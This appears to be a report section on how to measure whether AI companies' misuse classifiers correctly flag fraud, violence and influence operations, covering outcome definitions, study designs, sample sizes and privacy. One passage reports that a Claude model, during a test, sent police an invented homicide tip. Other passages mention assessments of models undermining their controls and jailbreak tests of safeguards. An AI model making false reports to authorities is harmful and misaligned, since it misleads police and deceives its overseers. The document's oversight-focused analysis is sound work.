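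By January 2027, OpenAI must start meeting the extra duties, which include reporting every six months instead of once a year. It doesn't have to break down its accuracy figures by official EU language, because the Act requires this only of very large platforms, not search engines. Such a breakdown could reveal that a classifier works well in English but often misclassifies Maltese text. However, for the second half of 2025, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube mistakenly reported by country.

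*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must also assess the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. An outside auditor or researcher could, in principle, check a random sample of unflagged chats, which appeals can't do.

It is unclear whether the law lets them do so, because the EU designated ChatGPT as a search engine and much of what people type into it isn't a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, the Commission can investigate related systems where applicable. But an investigation may not produce a useful measurement. Davy found that the first audits of large platforms barely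 discussed how to measure whether moderation works.

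## What outcome data would show whether the inferences are right?

Even an auditor who could read every chat would have only text to judge. To learn whether OpenAI was right about the man with the concert hall, someone has to decide what evidence would settle the question, then find out what he did next.

### Defining the outcome

Researchers have to choose an event, a time limit, and a person or body outside the AI company who can confirm that the event happened. The definitions below are one reasonable set.

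| Harm | Event | Time after the flag | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A victim pays someone the user controls | 12 months | The victim's bank or the police |
| Hacking | The user enters a system without permission | 12 months | The system's owner or a security firm |
| Violence | The user attacks someone | 30 days, and again at 12 months | Police or hospital records |
| Biological misuse | The user illegally obtains or makes a dangerous pathogen or toxin | 5 years | A public health laboratory or the police |

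People can take months to realise they are victims of fraud, and hackers can stay hidden in a network just as long, so a 30-day limit can miss both. For violence, the 30-day and 12-month limits test different claims. An attack within 30 days supports a company's judgement that the risk was imminent, while a later one shows only that the user was dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would count as an attack at 12 months but not at 30 days.

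Biological attacks are too rare for a study to wait for one, so the table uses an earlier step. Even that step is probably too rare for useful statistics. Companies may never have good outcome data on biological misuse and may have to keep relying on red-teaming.

Researchers should fix these definitions before they see any results, or they could keep extending the time limit until a flag looked correct. They also need a separate category for cases with unknown outcomes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. The best proof that a victim paid would be in a bank's records. If nobody asks the bank, the outcome is unknown, and recording it as "no fraud" would be a guess.

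A flag can be correct even if the AI didn't help with the event. If a man asks ChatGPT about knives and then attacks someone with a car, a flag for violent intent was correct. Whether the AI contributed is a separate question. In the Talos logs, for example, the operator's mining tools showed no sign of AI help.

### Why influence operations are easier to check

Covert influence campaigns have to publish something, so outsiders can check part of the outcome. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) has separate sections on what a group of users did with ChatGPT, what they did elsewhere, and what impact they had.

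Some ChatGPT users wrote prompts in Russian asking for social media posts, mostly in English, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claims to be in Israel. They also told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. This was suspicious, but the chats alone didn't show whether anyone had used the posts. OpenAI's investigators then found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

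The investigators also read 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. According to CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute, though the institute still claims the partnership on its website. None of this evidence depends on how someone interprets a prompt.

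Most of the posts got few views, though Telegram channels linked to the campaign generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads. At that level, a campaign is on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, which would be much harder to find out.

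A log can also contain false claims about the outcome. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. But the operators also claimed to have sent schools in Peru a fake official email about Ukraine, and OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, its highest rating so far.

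Checking public posts can confirm that a flag was right, but it can't reveal the campaigns OpenAI missed, because the investigators started from accounts they already suspected. To estimate sensitivity, OpenAI could take campaigns that journalists or social media companies found independently, identify those that used ChatGPT, and count how many it had flagged beforehand. Fraud and violence leave much less public evidence, so studying them requires other methods.

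### Five kinds of study

| Study | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what became of every referral | Share of referrals that were correct | Police may have prevented the harm |
| Compare known offenders' logs with ordinary logs | Sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio | Gives no base rate |
| Link a random sample of users to incident records | Base rate, sensitivity and precision | Needs a huge sample when the harm is rare |
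| Compare accounts just above and below a threshold | How much harm a response prevents | Applies only near the threshold |
| Plant invented cases | How often and how fast the system catches them | Real misuse may be harder to spot |

The simplest study would follow up referrals to police. Suppose OpenAI refers 200 users in a quarter. Police investigate 140 of them and find evidence, such as a message to an accomplice, that 35 were preparing violence. They never trace the other 60. The share preparing violence is 25% among the users police investigated. Among all 200, it could be anywhere from 17.5%, if none of the other 60 were preparing violence, to 47.5%, if all of them were. These figures assume that police were right about the 140. OpenAI would also need police to report back, which they seldom do for banks that make referrals.

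In the second kind of study, researchers start with people who have committed a crime and look back at their chats. Suppose they have logs from 50 offenders and 5,000 ordinary users of similar age, country and level of use. A classifier flags 40 of the offenders and 25 of the others. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.5%, so its likelihood ratio is 160. The researchers can't calculate precision by dividing 40 by the 65 flags, because they chose to include one offender for every 100 ordinary users. If 1 in 100,000 users were actually an offender, precision would be about 0.16%.

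The sensitivity estimate depends on how the researchers found the offenders. If police caught 30 of the 50 because the company had referred them, the classifier had necessarily flagged all 30. It flagged only 10 of the 20 whom police found in other ways, so a fairer estimate of its sensitivity is 50%. The classifier would also wrongly flag many more of the ordinary users if they were all crime writers than if they were drawn from the general public.

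The idea of comparing accounts near a threshold comes from education research. *Regression-Discontinuity Analysis* (Thistlethwaite and Campbell, 1960) compared students who had narrowly won a certificate of merit with students who had narrowly missed one. The two groups were so similar that later differences were probably due to the certificate.

An AI company could do the same with fraud. Suppose it automatically bans every account with a fraud score of 0.90 or more. It compares 10,000 accounts just below that score, which stay open, with 10,000 just above it. Over the next year, banks connect 200 users in the first group with a fraud and 120 in the second. About 2% of users near the threshold therefore commit fraud if the company does nothing (p), and a ban prevents about 40% of those cases (e). The company would otherwise have to guess these two values in the rule for setting a threshold.

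The outcomes have to come from banks because a banned user disappears from the company's logs. The method also depends on automatic bans. If reviewers ban only the most suspicious of the accounts above 0.90, the company can't treat everyone in the upper group as banned.

Planted cases test the whole system, including the people in it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got fake explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI company could add invented conversations to its real traffic without telling the reviewers, and record how many reach an investigator and how long they take. It should include harmless ones, such as a convincing plot for a thriller, to test whether reviewers clear them.

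A good result on planted cases could overstate how well a method detects real misuse, since Reflection AI's probe missed far more misuse in deployment data than in red-teaming. The company planting the cases would also have to make sure that none of them reached the police. In October, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

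### When the response prevents the outcome

Bans and arrests can make accurate flags look wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 referred users would have attacked someone and police stop 27 of them. Researchers who counted only attacks would find three and conclude that 3% of the referrals were correct, when the true figure was 30%.

No company should measure this by referring a random half of its high-risk users and doing nothing about the rest, even though that experiment would be the most reliable way to do it. When a man has named his ex-girlfriend and a deadline, leaving him alone risks her life to collect data, without her consent. Doctors generally assign treatments at random only when experts are unsure which is better, and nobody would doubt that referring this man is better than doing nothing.

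Assigning responses at random is easier to defend when a company doesn't know what works. For accounts with weak signs of spam, it could choose at random which users to warn and which to limit temporarily. Both groups get a response, and a mistake does little harm.

For violence, researchers can record what police find when they intervene, such as poison or a message to a hitman. They can also run a new classifier on old logs from a period when the company referred very few users to police. The outcomes have already happened, so the new classifier can't have changed them. But if it flags someone who still seems dangerous, the company has to act, and that person's later behaviour can no longer show whether the flag was right. Old bans may also have changed some outcomes, and the company may have deleted many of the logs.

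### Ten million users for 100 events

If an event happens to 1 in 100,000 users during the study, researchers who want to observe about 100 events need to follow

100 ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000) = 10,000,000 users

A hundred events is a sensible target for measuring sensitivity. The next table covers the case where the classifier has flagged 80% of the users who cause an event.

| Users followed | Expected events | 95% range for sensitivity |
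|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 million | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Researchers have to base the sample size on how often the event itself occurs. If 1 in 100,000 users plans violence but only one in ten of those carries it out, researchers would need 100 million users to expect 100 attacks. If they could link only half of the attacks to the right account, they would need 200 million users to expect 100 linked attacks.

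ChatGPT has enough users for this, since 10 million is less than 1% of 1.2 billion. Matching users to the right records is harder. Suppose the researchers match accounts to police records by name and date of birth, and assign 1 in 10,000 users someone else's conviction. Among 10 million users, that would produce about 1,000 wrong matches and at most 100 right ones. The outcome data would then have the same base-rate problem as the classifier they were supposed to test.

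Measuring precision takes much less work, because researchers only have to follow up the people the classifier flags. In the chatbot example, those are about 10,000 harmless users out of the 10 million, plus 90 of the 100 who cause an event. Measuring sensitivity also requires finding the ten people the classifier missed among nearly 10 million others. A study that starts with known offenders avoids that search, so it is the more practical way to estimate sensitivity to rare violence.

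Fraud would be a better place to start. If 1 in 1,000 users committed fraud, 100,000 users would be enough to expect 100 cases.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how accurate a diagnostic test is without knowing who has the disease. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two imperfect tests and two groups of people, when the disease is more common in one group. Their method is an early example of a latent class model, in which each person's true status is a hidden category and the estimated error rates are those that best explain how the tests agree and disagree.

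Suppose a company has two signals that a user is a scammer: a classifier's flag on the user's chats and a bank's complaint about payments to the user. The company counts each signal among 2,000 new accounts and 2,000 older ones.

| Signals | New accounts | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 105 |
| Only the classifier | 370 | 235 |
| Only the bank | 150 | 105 |
| Neither | 1,090 | 1,555 |

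There are six unknowns: the base rate in each group, and the sensitivity and false positive rate of each signal. Each column gives three independent facts, because the fourth number follows from the total, so there are six equations. The equation for accounts with both signals is

share with both = b × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂

where b is the base rate in the group, s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities, and f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates. The other rows have similar equations.

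The solution is that 40% of the new accounts and 10% of the older ones belong to scammers. The classifier flags 80% of scammers and 10% of honest users, while banks complain about 60% and 5%. For the new accounts, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.195, or 390 of 2,000, which matches the table. (A mirror-image solution swaps scammers and honest users. Researchers can rule it out if they are confident that both signals are more common among scammers.)

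The method works only if each signal is equally accurate in both groups and the two signals' errors are independent. Independence is plausible here because the bank hasn't read the chats, but it fails badly if both signals come from the same text.

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 users are scammers, and the company uses two classifiers that both read the chats. Both flag the same 90 scammers and the same 285 people who train staff to spot scams. If they also agree about everyone in a second group, the model will estimate that neither classifier makes mistakes and that 3.75% of these 10,000 users are scammers. But the hidden category it has found is people whose chats sound like scams. Only 1% of the users are scammers, and 76% of the flags are wrong.

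Adding more classifiers wouldn't help, nor would adding reviewers who read the same chats and are misled by the same things. Statisticians can model the shared mistakes, but this adds unknowns, and with only two signals the counts can no longer determine them all. They would then need more assumptions, or to know whether some of the users actually misused the AI.

### Privacy and linked records

Linking 10 million users' flags to police records could show whether the company wrongly suspects people, but it would also put nearly 10 million harmless people into a new database. This is a serious objection because hackers and governments would want the database too. Asking users for permission would remove much of the problem, but few scammers would agree to take part.

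A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could link the company's data to police records. The company would send it a coded identity, a score and a date for each user, but no chats. The police would send coded identities and offences. The office would match the two lists, publish only totals and delete the matches. This would keep users' criminal records from the company and the names of flagged users from the police.

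Some risks would remain. A court could order the office to hand over the matches before it deleted them. Small totals can also identify people, so statistics offices often withhold them, and this could hide most of the results on violence. The biggest problem may be that, to match accounts reliably, the company would have to collect names and dates of birth from people who could previously use the service without giving them.

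The company could limit what it keeps by deleting the text of chats early. A year-long study needs each user's score and coded identity for the whole year, but the text could be deleted much sooner. Researchers could then test the original scores, but they couldn't later try a better classifier on the same conversations.

The objection is much weaker for the smaller studies. When OpenAI refers a user, the police already have that person's messages, so asking later what officers found adds very little intrusion. Planted cases involve no real user's chats. For fraud, a linked sample of 100,000 might be worth the loss of privacy if a company would otherwise keep banning people on untested evidence. Linking 10 million people to police records to study violence would be much harder to justify, particularly if most of the matches were wrong. Random checks of unflagged accounts are in some ways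 more intrusive than linking scores, because reviewers read the chats themselves.

### What OpenAI has promised to publish

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It will describe how the company detects and responds to violence and other risks, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't listed the measures it will report, so the company can decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

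The timing limits what the first edition can show about outcomes. If OpenAI refers someone in December 2026, a 12-month follow-up ends in December 2027. To report the results, OpenAI would have to return to the same referrals in later editions, and it hasn't said that it will.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the post that announced the report gave no figures for banned or paused accounts or for users OpenAI wrongly treats as under 18. It also didn't define the "warning signs" that make ChatGPT more cautious. The age errors should be fairly easy to study, because adults can prove their age through an outside company and OpenAI could at least count those who do. Like appeals, though, this count would miss everyone who doesn't try to correct the mistake.

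Outside assessors are also starting work at OpenAI, but on a different problem. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI says the initial work covers "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

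The assessments by Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire examine what an AI might do wrong, and none is designed to check whether OpenAI judged its users correctly. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour by models. METR will look for misbehaviour by models during training, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings.

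OpenAI's longer-term plans come closer to providing outcome data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that outsiders would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent models from giving extra help with hacking and biology. OpenAI has already had the UK's AI Security Institute attack its safeguards against biological misuse. Such tests can show which dangerous requests get through, but not how many of the people whose requests OpenAI blocks are ordinary biologists.

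The arrangements could still serve as a model for an audit of misuse detection. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the public report, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

An audit of misuse detection would need better access to staff than the current assessors have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, an auditor who saw only the final decision might not learn that staff had disagreed.

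GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months. It proposes starting with at least three areas, all about how companies control the AI models they use internally. Misuse by customers isn't one of them, but a company could add it.

### The minimum a useful report would contain

For each kind of misuse, a company would need to publish at least:

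- the number of users and conversations it screened, and the number it flagged, banned and referred;
- the share of flags that were correct in a random sample, with the size of the sample and the definition of "correct";
- the number of unflagged accounts it checked at random, and how many involved misuse;
- the number of referrals that police investigated, and in how many they found evidence of preparation, found none, or didn't report back;
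- arrests, charges and convictions, with the offence;
- known attacks, frauds and break-ins by its users, including those it had never flagged and those it had flagged but not referred;
- the time from the first flag to a human review, and from the review to a referral;
- appeals and reversals, by the reason for the ban;
- updated outcomes for earlier periods, using the same definitions and time limits.

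OpenAI should be able to get most counts of flags, bans, referrals, delays and appeals from its own records. The random checks would need extra reviewers, and the police results would need cooperation from agencies in many countries. In the first few editions, "didn't report back" might well be the largest category, but readers would at least know how many referrals had no known outcome.
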